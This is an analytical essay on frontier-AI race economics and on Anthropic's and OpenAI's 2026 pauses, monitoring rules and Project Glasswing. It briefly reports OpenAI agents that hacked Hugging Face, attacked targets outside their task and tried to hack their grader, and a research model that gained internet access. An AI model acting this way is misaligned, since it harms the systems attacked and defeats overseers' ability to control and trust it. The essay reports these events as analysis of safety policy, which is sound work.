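Haste is best documented among rivals who are roughly level, or who can't tell whether they are. The biologists Hill and Stein studied couldn't see whether another team was pulling ahead. The top American AI companies are in a similar position, since several are close together and keep their best models hidden for weeks or months.

There is some evidence that followers hurry more than leaders. In Igami's study, new entrants innovated before established firms, and Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win. Their own experiment adds little to this evidence. None of these studies followed a clear leader as its rivals caught up, so the idea that an eroding lead makes leaders rush is still mostly a theoretical prediction.

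Competition shortened the biologists' work by about 11 to 20 percent in the archive and by about a third in the survey. Equivalent reductions in a six-month AI project would be three to five weeks and about two months. That could matter a great deal if all the lost time came out of safety testing, but it is far from the total loss of patience in the simplest preemption game.

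## What changes if moving too fast could ruin everyone?

A disaster that would hit every developer can make restraint the better choice even for a selfish leader, but only if slowing down lowers the risk or leads rivals to slow down too. Economists who include such a disaster in their models of a race disagree about whether the danger deters anyone, mostly because they assume different things about what a rival does when the leader holds back.

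A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about an 11 percent chance over a year. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in ability. A pause ends the step hazard at once, but the state hazard lasts until safety research catches up.

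### Racing, pacing and two cutoffs

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is its total progress to date. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the hazard rises with its distance above it. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means staying level with the threshold by moving at speed *g*.

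Development costs nothing, and firm *i* with capability $A_i$ and a rival at $A_j$ earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

so its own progress raises profit at rate α and the rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 1 − *g*, and their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard is smaller than this extra growth, racing is worth more to both firms than pacing, and they cannot sustain joint pacing.

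A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Its rival's progress hurts it either way, so by slowing down it loses profit growth of (1 − *g*)α. Slowing down against a rival that always races is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger than this loss.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
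| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as it is under the real, rising hazard. In the middle row, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example of the middle case. They set α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and the discount rate to 3, and choose a hazard whose effective value, 0.9, lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Each firm's payoff is the present value of all its future profits divided by its current profit rate. If two level firms both race from the threshold, each gets 1/(3 − 2 + 1 + 0.9), or 0.3448. If both pace, each gets 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4. Both firms do better when both pace, but each does best to race if it expects the other to race.

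Faster safety research favours pacing. If the threshold rose at 0.7 instead of 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged, the effective hazard would fall to about 0.62, because racing firms would pull away from the threshold more slowly. But the upper cutoff would fall to 0.6, below the effective hazard, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium. If the hazard rises gently enough with distance from the threshold, however, firms can still settle into racing even when safety research moves almost as fast as they do.

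### Letting the follower catch up

Suppose that, in the same example, the leader has a capability of 0.2, exactly on the threshold, and the follower has 0.1. If the leader slows to half speed while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability.

| The leader | The follower | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
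| Races | Races | 0.3448 |
| Paces until level, then races | Races throughout | 0.3396 |
| Paces throughout | Races until level, then paces | 0.3699 |

Fudenberg and Koh report the first two payoffs, and the third follows from their formulas. If the follower never slows, a leader that slows gets a short safe period but loses its head start, and ends up 1.5 percent worse off. If the follower slows once it has caught up, the leader gains 7 percent. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least about a one-in-six chance that the follower will do the same.

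The follower in this arrangement races until it catches up, although this sounds unfair to the leader. If the follower moved more slowly, joint pacing would start later and the leader would be less willing to wait.

In this model, a shrinking lead makes restraint more attractive, contrary to the use-it-or-lose-it argument. With these numbers, the leader is better off letting the follower catch up only if its head start is below about 0.29, nearly three times the head start in the example. A leader further ahead would have to hold back for so long that it would rather race and keep its advantage.

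This result depends on how the leader benefits from being ahead. In the model, being ahead brings extra profit every day but never locks a rival out. A leader that expected its AI to speed up its own research until nobody could catch up would lose much more by waiting. The model also assumes that the follower never copies the leader, so the gap closes only when the leader slows down. If the follower did copy, the two would draw level sooner, and the leader would lose less time by waiting.

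Restraint also has to come early. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, pausing means giving up growth and living with a dangerous model until safety research makes it safe, so the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the danger. If the leader is only a little above the threshold, its best plan can be to race briefly and then stop. In one example, the threshold rises at nine-tenths of full speed. A leader that matched that speed would let the follower close the gap only very slowly, but one that first moves further ahead can stop completely, and the follower then catches up ten times as fast.

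All this assumes that the follower's weaker model is harmless. *Agreements Have a Clock* instead gives each side its own chance of causing a catastrophe. When a leader that is 12 months ahead pauses for a year but continues its safety research, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere in the world falls only from 99 to 94 percent. If the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, the pause cuts the probability from 94 to 62 percent. If the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the pause cuts it to 47 percent. The scenario is deliberately dangerous, so the differences between these probabilities are more informative than their levels. They suggest that a leader with a careless rival should share its safety methods, even if it guards everything else.

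### What rivals cannot see

In the model so far, firms see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm can then secretly race to build a lead before its rival responds, and keep that lead because the rival can't move faster than it does.

In the example, if the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, a firm that cheated without its rival ever noticing would get 0.417, compared with 0.4 for pacing. Once the rival notices, it races too, which makes cheating less valuable. Both firms pace if cheating is detected within about 0.61 units of time, by which point the cheating firm would have a secret lead of about 0.3. If detection takes longer, each firm would do better to cheat. If the hazard is high enough, firms pace however long detection takes, and if it is low enough, they never do.

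A delay like this occurred with Claude Mythos Preview. A company would shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track its unreleased models, and Fudenberg and Koh argue that firms can benefit from committing to this. A leader that wants to slow down therefore has a selfish reason to open its labs to inspection, as long as its rivals do the same.

*Racing to Ruin*, which the same two economists finished in July, looks at firms that cannot restart after they stop. In its model, the danger comes only from developing AI, so once both firms stop, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends by the time the extra profit from a little more progress no longer makes up for the risk. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and want to stop too.

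A firm might be slow to notice that its rival has stopped, though. In the paper's example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, the rival's progress lowers it at 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard rate is 1. If the unit of time is a year, racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profits, racing forever is worth 1.2 years, and stopping alone beside a rival that never finds out is worth 0.7. Even so, racing forever is an equilibrium only if a firm would need more than 15 years, on average, to notice that its rival had stopped. When the danger is this great, two firms that trust each other to be sensible can avoid racing even with very poor monitoring.

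Distrust does more damage. Each firm may suspect that the other will never stop, whatever happens. A government that did not believe in the danger would behave in much the same way. If news travels instantly, a firm should stop first when it thinks there is at least a 5 percent chance that its rival is sensible. The threshold is this low because racing is so deadly in the example. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the formulas give a threshold of 13 percent.

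With delayed news, faster detection can make cooperation harder. If each firm puts the chance of a sensible rival at about 8 percent, the result depends on how long a stop takes to come to light:

| Average time to notice a stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Over 28 months | Sensible firms stop together, or all race |
| Between 7 and 28 months | All race until disaster |
| Under 7 months | Stopping first pays, so endless racing is less likely |

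The middle row is odd because quicker news makes it less risky to keep racing while waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. Once news is very quick, stopping first becomes a reasonable gamble, because a sensible rival will soon follow. Improving monitoring from poor to mediocre could therefore be worse than no improvement for governments that hardly trust each other.

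In this model, the main considerations for a leader with a shrinking lead are how quickly a rival would see it stop and whether the rival would respond. The size of the lead matters little because the two firms start level and move at the same speed.

### Ruin that deters nobody

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a much darker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V*, of which the other gets a share *S*. The system is safe with probability π. If it is not, each side suffers a loss *D*, whoever deployed it. The payoffs for leading and following are

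$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both. A state that compares leading with following can cross it out. It then prefers to lead whenever the prize exceeds

$$\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

and the size of the disaster has no effect on the choice.

For example, suppose deployment costs 1 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, each side loses 20 in a disaster, and the winner takes the whole prize. Each state would rather deploy than let the other do it once the prize exceeds 1.25, but deploying is better than nobody deploying only when the prize exceeds 6.25. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". At a prize of 4, the leader expects to lose 1.8 and the follower expects to lose 4, so both would be better off if nobody deployed. A worse disaster widens the range. If each side lost 100 in a disaster,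 the upper limit would rise to 26.25 and the lower one would stay at 1.25.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that does not launch a first strike can expect to survive, so attacking becomes less attractive as the expected destruction from war increases. In the AGI race, a state that holds back still suffers if its rival deploys an unsafe system. He applies the same argument to Washington and Beijing in an article for the Lowy Institute.

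The pressure to deploy is stronger if a state thinks it is the more careful of the two. Suppose it puts its own chance of building a safe system at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent. If a disaster counts as a loss of 20, being first is worth an extra 2 because it stops the less careful rival from going first. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy however small the prize. Tan calls the extra 2 a "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in the public statements of the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each leader may sincerely believe their own company is the safest, but at most one of them can be right.

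This model gives the most support to a leader who feels that time is running out. Tan expects a leader to be patient if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is far from being able to deploy. Once the rival gets close, the leader is again in danger of being beaten and might rush out an unfinished system. A lead therefore leaves time for safety work only while it is large.

### Why the conclusions differ

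*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, uses a simpler game that shows where the disagreement lies. The United States and China each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c*.

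Take *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.2 as an illustration. Each cell shows what one country can expect.

| Expected loss from accelerating (*c*) | Its choice | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Normal pace | 70 | 42 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 78 | 60 |
| 30 | Normal pace | 70 | 22 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 58 | 40 |

With an expected loss of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would be better off at the normal pace. With an expected loss of 30, a country prefers the normal pace if it expects its rival to keep to it. This preference holds when the expected loss *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 18 here.

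In the last column, accelerating is better by 18 in both cases. Once the rival is accelerating, a country faces the same risk of disaster whatever it does, so the loss cancels out, as it does for Tan. Tan says that his game starts with the race under way and takes the opponent's acceleration as given, whereas the RAND game models the choice before the race begins. So the danger deters a country only if it thinks its rival might hold back.

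In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader is better off than either column suggests because it sets the frontier. When it slows down, the danger falls immediately and stays lower until the follower catches up, so a high enough hazard makes slowing down worthwhile even against a rival that always races. In Tan's game, holding back does not reduce the danger, because the rival is ready to deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment.

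Tan's assumption fits the American companies, which are nearly level with each other, better than it fits the United States and China, since a Chinese company could not have matched an American release the following day. An American slowdown would have bought some time, but less with each month that the lead shrank. In that respect, as a lead erodes, the leader's situation becomes less like Fudenberg and Koh's model and more like Tan's. This is at least as much a reason to use the time for restraint and an agreement with the follower as it is a reason to speed up.

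The decision to stop also depends on whether the danger ends afterward. At the end of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh sketch a version of their model in which the danger never goes away once the technology exists, so only further increases in risk restrain a firm. A high but steady danger makes firms race longer because they have little future left to protect, which the economists call having "nothing left to lose". In their September model, the danger persists during a pause but ends once safety research catches up. A leader considering a stop therefore has to judge whether it would make existing AI systems safer over time, which depends on how well safety research is going.

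The RAND economists also model a repeated version of their game, in which each round may pass without anyone reaching AGI. Cooperation is easier while AGI is far off, because both sides expect many more rounds in which to reward or punish each other. If each round has a 90 percent chance of passing without AGI, and ordinary AI brings moderate returns that are higher when both countries keep a normal pace than when both accelerate, the threat of permanent acceleration can keep both cooperating. That threat weakens as AGI gets nearer. A leader that wants an agreement would therefore do better to seek it early, when it also has a larger lead to bargain with.

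*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, is more pessimistic. It lets the two countries sabotage each other and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although cooperation would bring the fastest growth. New weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes worsen the outcome. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

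### How many rivals, and how much they copy

A shrinking lead also means that more developers reach the front. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

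Tan's suicide region appears here too, but only when there are more than a critical number of competitors. Below that number, giving every firm more resources makes a disaster less likely, because firms with something to lose spend part of the extra on safety. Above it, more resources make a disaster more likely. Policies that restrict compute for everyone could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few firms.

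According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm's credible promise to go slower should lead its competitors to slow as well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds a weaker effect. When one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. Their response depends on how the prize is divided, and they might not slow at all.

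In that paper's main scenario, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, with about a 4 percent chance. The 75 percent is an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario, and nobody can estimate it with confidence. The model is more useful for comparing a common rule with safety work. If every laboratory put a quarter of its compute into safety but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Most of the danger in the model comes from the race to be first. If there were no prize for winning, over 90 percent of the gap between 75 and 4 percent would disappear, even if each laboratory still ignored the harm its speed did to the others.

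Copying can weaken that contest. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the extra danger its research created. The laboratories would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Real leaks erode a lead much more slowly, over months, so the leader still has something to win in the meantime. Publication would also help foreign rivals outside the group.

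In the other models too, a larger prize for second place weakens the incentive to rush. In the illustration of the RAND game, raising the second country's prize from 40 to 80 cuts the gain from accelerating from 18 to 6, so a loss of 10 from disaster is enough to make restraint possible. In the Tan example, giving the follower a quarter of the prize doubles the threshold for deployment from 1.25 to 2.5, and the suicide region disappears once the follower gets four-ninths. Tan proposes windfall clauses, which are agreements to share the winner's gains, for this purpose. A leak that lets a rival build its own version of the leader's AI would also give the rival some of the prize, without any treaty.

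Leaks reduce the pressure to race only if the follower can still benefit after the leader has won. Tan assumes it can't, because the first state to deploy AGI would dominate the other in every field. If he is right, a copy that arrives five months late is almost useless, and the leader has strong reason to hurry. If the follower can catch up and prosper, being first matters less, and the danger of moving too fast counts for more.

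## Can a leader spend a short lead on safety and defence?

A leader can use its lead to make its own models safer or to help others prepare for what those models can do. A lead of a few months leaves only weeks for such work. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up some time for it in 2026. Their experience suggests that weeks are enough to tighten security and find software flaws, but probably not to make much stronger AI safe, or even to fix most of those flaws.

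### Six months out of two years

In a February 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could spend six months making sure its own AI was safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, neither could wait, because each would fear the other's unsafe systems and being dominated. He agreed with people who said that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down without a lead.

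He proposed creating the margin mainly through the export controls he had just argued for in his essay on DeepSeek, rather than by speeding up, which would leave less time to be careful. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

The lead was never nearly two years. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's estimate from November 2026 that the top American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A quarter of the lead, the proportion in his example, is about five weeks if the lead is five months, and about three weeks for a company three months ahead of its nearest American competitor.

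A lead that settles at a steady size can partly grow back after the leader uses some of it. In the illustrative model of a leaking lead, a leader with a six-month gap that stopped all progress for six weeks would lose about 1.3 months of its lead. After returning to full speed, it would regain half of that loss in about seven months. Such a leader could manage several short pauses spread over a few years, but not a single long one. If its AI were already speeding up its research enough for the lead to compound, even a short pause would shrink the lead more.

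### The pacing proposals

Amodei did not always think extra time would be useful. In his September essay, he recalls that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because the models of the time could not act on their own or deceive anyone effectively. Trying to make AI safe by studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

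An incident in the summer of 2026 did much to change Amodei's mind. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly an employee's access, so that others could check its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

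In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) highlights Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the size of the American lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, since slowing by more could let those projects pull ahead.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk. But he estimates that an American slowdown could provide six to twelve months at most, and only if the United States were willing to end up level with China. Any further delay would have to come from a wider lead or an agreement. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to have by 2028 would be long enough, but it would arrive after the period in which Amodei expects dangerous swarms.

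Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead could provide, so an international agreement is probably essential.

The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and the government could block training as well as releases. The most novel proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. The aim is to stop *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, from running without human involvement.

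Lifland and his colleagues estimated the rule's effect if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would be delayed longer, by 3.5 to 5 months, probably because more waits would have accumulated by then. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. A five-month delay would use up about the whole measured lead over China if Chinese companies kept their old pace, but they would also have weaker American models to copy.

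Amodei also wants a regulator to block any model that passes a set threshold of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. In September he had considered capping the compute that companies use for research instead. Parekh says Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers caps because thresholds require someone to decide whether a model is safe enough. Lifland says the science of risk assessment is so immature that these decisions would be contested.

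### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will use the time to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the American companies are to one another.

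The delay will probably slow Anthropic much less than that, because its research continues in the meantime and better methods will be ready when pretraining starts. Lifland's team estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland himself thinks the estimate is slightly low.

Anthropic is also trying out a much shorter waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model to make future models more capable, although safety and security staff may use it. If the company kept this up while AI took over more of its research, Lifland expects it to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the later milestone by about four, a larger effect than that of the six-week postponement.

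Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the proposed slowdown absurdly small. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

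Moving staff may turn out to be a greater sacrifice. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams that make its models more capable. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. Nobody has estimated how much this slows the company down.

Some of the costs are commercial. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. The company had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

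Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). That fits the idea that a short delay does a leader little harm. But rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption had spread over the same weekend and may have affected the price. One morning's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks is also poor evidence.

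Amodei acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's case for why a safety-minded company should lead at all. He says that a leading company has more influence on its competitors' safety practices, partly because the people those competitors want to hire ask for the same practices. But leading also speeds up the whole field. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would make that decision itself, and it had said a few weeks earlier that its AI met the company's own threshold for dramatically speeding up its research.

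### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's largest attempt to use a lead for defence, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic expected others to match the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview eventually, so it kept the model off the market and gave selected organisations a chance to repair their software first. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic set aside $100 million in free usage for them and other participants.

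The model found flaws very quickly. By 22 May, the roughly 50 partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, as reported in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That is over 200 a day. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* gives some of the details:

| Where the model searched | What it found |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare's critical systems | About 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity |
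| Mozilla's Firefox 150 | 271 flaws, all patched |
| Over 1,000 open-source projects | 6,202 flaws flagged as serious |

Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic said in May that progress was now limited by how fast flaws could be checked, reported and patched, and when it later expanded the programme, it shifted its support towards that work. The security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Mozilla's experience shows that an organisation can fix flaws quickly when it controls its own code and has the staff to do it. But many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and a patch protects people only after they install it.

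Schneier also disputes that the model was better at finding flaws than its competitors, and he criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would settle the matter. If he is right, Anthropic had little or no lead to spend. Mozilla's results are some evidence against his view. The 271 flaws were more than ten times what a comparable scan of Firefox 148 had found with Claude Opus 4. But this compares Mythos Preview with an older Anthropic model, not with other companies' best models at the time.

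The period in which only defenders had the model was short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made a large jump in hacking skill in April. Anthropic began selling a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, to the general public on 9 June, nine weeks after the programme began. But Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse, so the more important date for attackers is when a comparable model becomes available without them.

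scaling01 expected China to need longer, about eleven months from the limited release. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, not years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* linked the warning to the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, said that it could already reach the level of Mythos by switching between other companies' public models.

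China had probably not caught up by July, when Kimi K3 still did clearly worse than the best American models in the British and American institutes' hacking tests. The institutes could test only the models that Chinese companies had released, and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have much better unreleased ones.

Defence is a good use for a lead that is about to disappear, because the benefit remains after rivals catch up. Once Mozilla has repaired a flaw, a Chinese model that arrives a year later cannot exploit it. The leader gains this without acting against anyone, and Anthropic gained it by delaying a sale rather than by training faster. The benefit is limited, because programmers keep writing new flaws and each stronger model finds old ones that its predecessor missed. But defence can produce results within months, which is the main requirement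 of the act-now argument, at least where the owners of the software can keep up.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses were responses to accidents. After the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, and put its largest training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that OpenAI used the time to strengthen its test environments and try to break into them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, many jobs stayed paused longer, until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

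OpenAI also began to monitor its models more closely. Under the new rules, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must pause the training run (Fortune, 2026).

Two weeks of repairs in August were evidently not enough to keep OpenAI's models contained, and the company had to stop again about a month later. OpenAI said in November that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In between, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the whole industry would slow down. Willison (2026) quotes him warning that the need for AI in defence must not "become an excuse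 for recklessness".

The pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all of OpenAI's research, the delay would have been much shorter than the roughly five months by which the best American models led the best Chinese ones. The pauses also can't explain why Anthropic had moved ahead of OpenAI, since Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index in June. In late September OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns, and its agents' attacks led it to notify more than 100 organisations, so it is impossible to separate the effects of the pauses from those of the accidents.

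The monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. It adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers. If it covered all research, and if research speed rises with the square root of compute, it would slow OpenAI by about 9 percent, or one month a year. The actual slowdown is smaller because the system covers only some of the work. A leader could sustain that slowdown for years, but it could not repeat a long pause every year.

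On the day OpenAI announced these changes, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Less than four weeks later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

### Does slowing down help China?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins, and thinks Amodei's proposal would help China win. Anthropic's own earlier statements had given critics some support. According to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), the company said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. Two months later Amodei, its chief executive, wanted American companies to slow down.

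The two positions are compatible if export controls and measures against distillation come first, as Amodei has argued since 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The American advantage in compute supports this, as long as the controls hold. The objection is therefore stronger the more time the leader wants to spend. A 14-day wait is a small part of any plausible lead over China, but a slowdown of a year or two would need China's agreement or a much larger lead.

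Bauschard doubts that a lead in models matters as much as both sides assume. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but notes that a country might have the best model while its rival has more factories, robots and engineers. He thinks a lead matters when it lets one side do something specific that the other cannot counter, such as attack weapons systems undetected. Mythos Preview comes closer to providing that kind of advantage than a lead of a few points on a general index does. If most leads are less useful than this, a leader can spend more of its time on safety than Amodei thinks it can.

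Bauschard also finds Amodei's picture of China inconsistent, because in discussing safety Amodei fears that AI will escape human control, but in discussing China he fears that AI will serve the Chinese state well enough for it to dominate democracies militarily. However, Amodei does say that Chinese projects would run the same risk of losing control, and that domination is the danger if they keep control.

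### Who decides how much to spend?

Many critics distrust the companies more than the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader gains if everyone slows down together, because it stays ahead. But Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind Anthropic, also welcomed the proposal, so a leader's self-interest cannot fully explain the support for it.

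Anthropic had earlier suggested a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause AI, but Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Mowshowitz considers even the industry's best safety practices woefully inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's account, a company can set an example without being in first place.

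Anthropic has tried to address this distrust by letting the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Their presence makes it harder to break a promise secretly, but the promises are weak. Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments and has not made them permanent. OpenAI says it will work on shared standards for when development should slow or stop. In an essay published in November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI may become before safeguards are proven, but Parekh notes that they give governments no role and propose no enforcement.

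Amodei wants Congress to make this decision instead of the companies. Until it does, each company can shorten its own delays whenever a competitor gets close. American companies are usually close to each other, so voluntary restraint is most likely to fail between them, even if the lead over China would allow longer delays.

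## Does a shrinking lead make acting alone rational?

A shrinking lead makes acting alone rational only if the leader has a move that works within months, keeps working after rivals catch up and harms the leader less than losing its position would. Political scientists have worked out when a declining state does better to fight than to wait, and a lead of a few months fits part of their theory well. But an AI system built in a hurry may destroy what the leader hoped to gain, and rivals who see a bid for dominance have a reason to sabotage it.

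### What counts as a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in 2014 as a superiority, technological or otherwise, that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote this definition in *Against racing to AGI* and explain that if the winner of an AI race could not dominate the losers, the losers might catch up in time, and losing would be much less frightening.

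Advocates see several ways to gain such an advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists new weapons of mass destruction and machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy, and describes a possible turning point after which the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. The closest precedent is the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

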